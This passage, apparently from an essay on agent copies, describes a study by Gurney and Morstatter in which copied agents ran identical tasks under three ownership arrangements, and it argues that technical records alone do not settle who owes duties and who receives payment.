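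A complete technical record does not determine who owes what. Gurney and Morstatter ran the same 64 tasks under three arrangements. In one, each copy was a new supplier that took on duties and earned the payment. In another, the original's owner licensed the copied skill, temporary workers without accounts did the tasks, and the owner collected the money. The third was the family with shared duties. The work was identical in all three, including the agents' planned routes and finishing times. The arrangements differed in who owned the copy, who owed the work and who received the payment, all of which the designers had fixed before the agents started. The shop would likewise have to decide before noon who is responsible for B's offers. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit liabilities.
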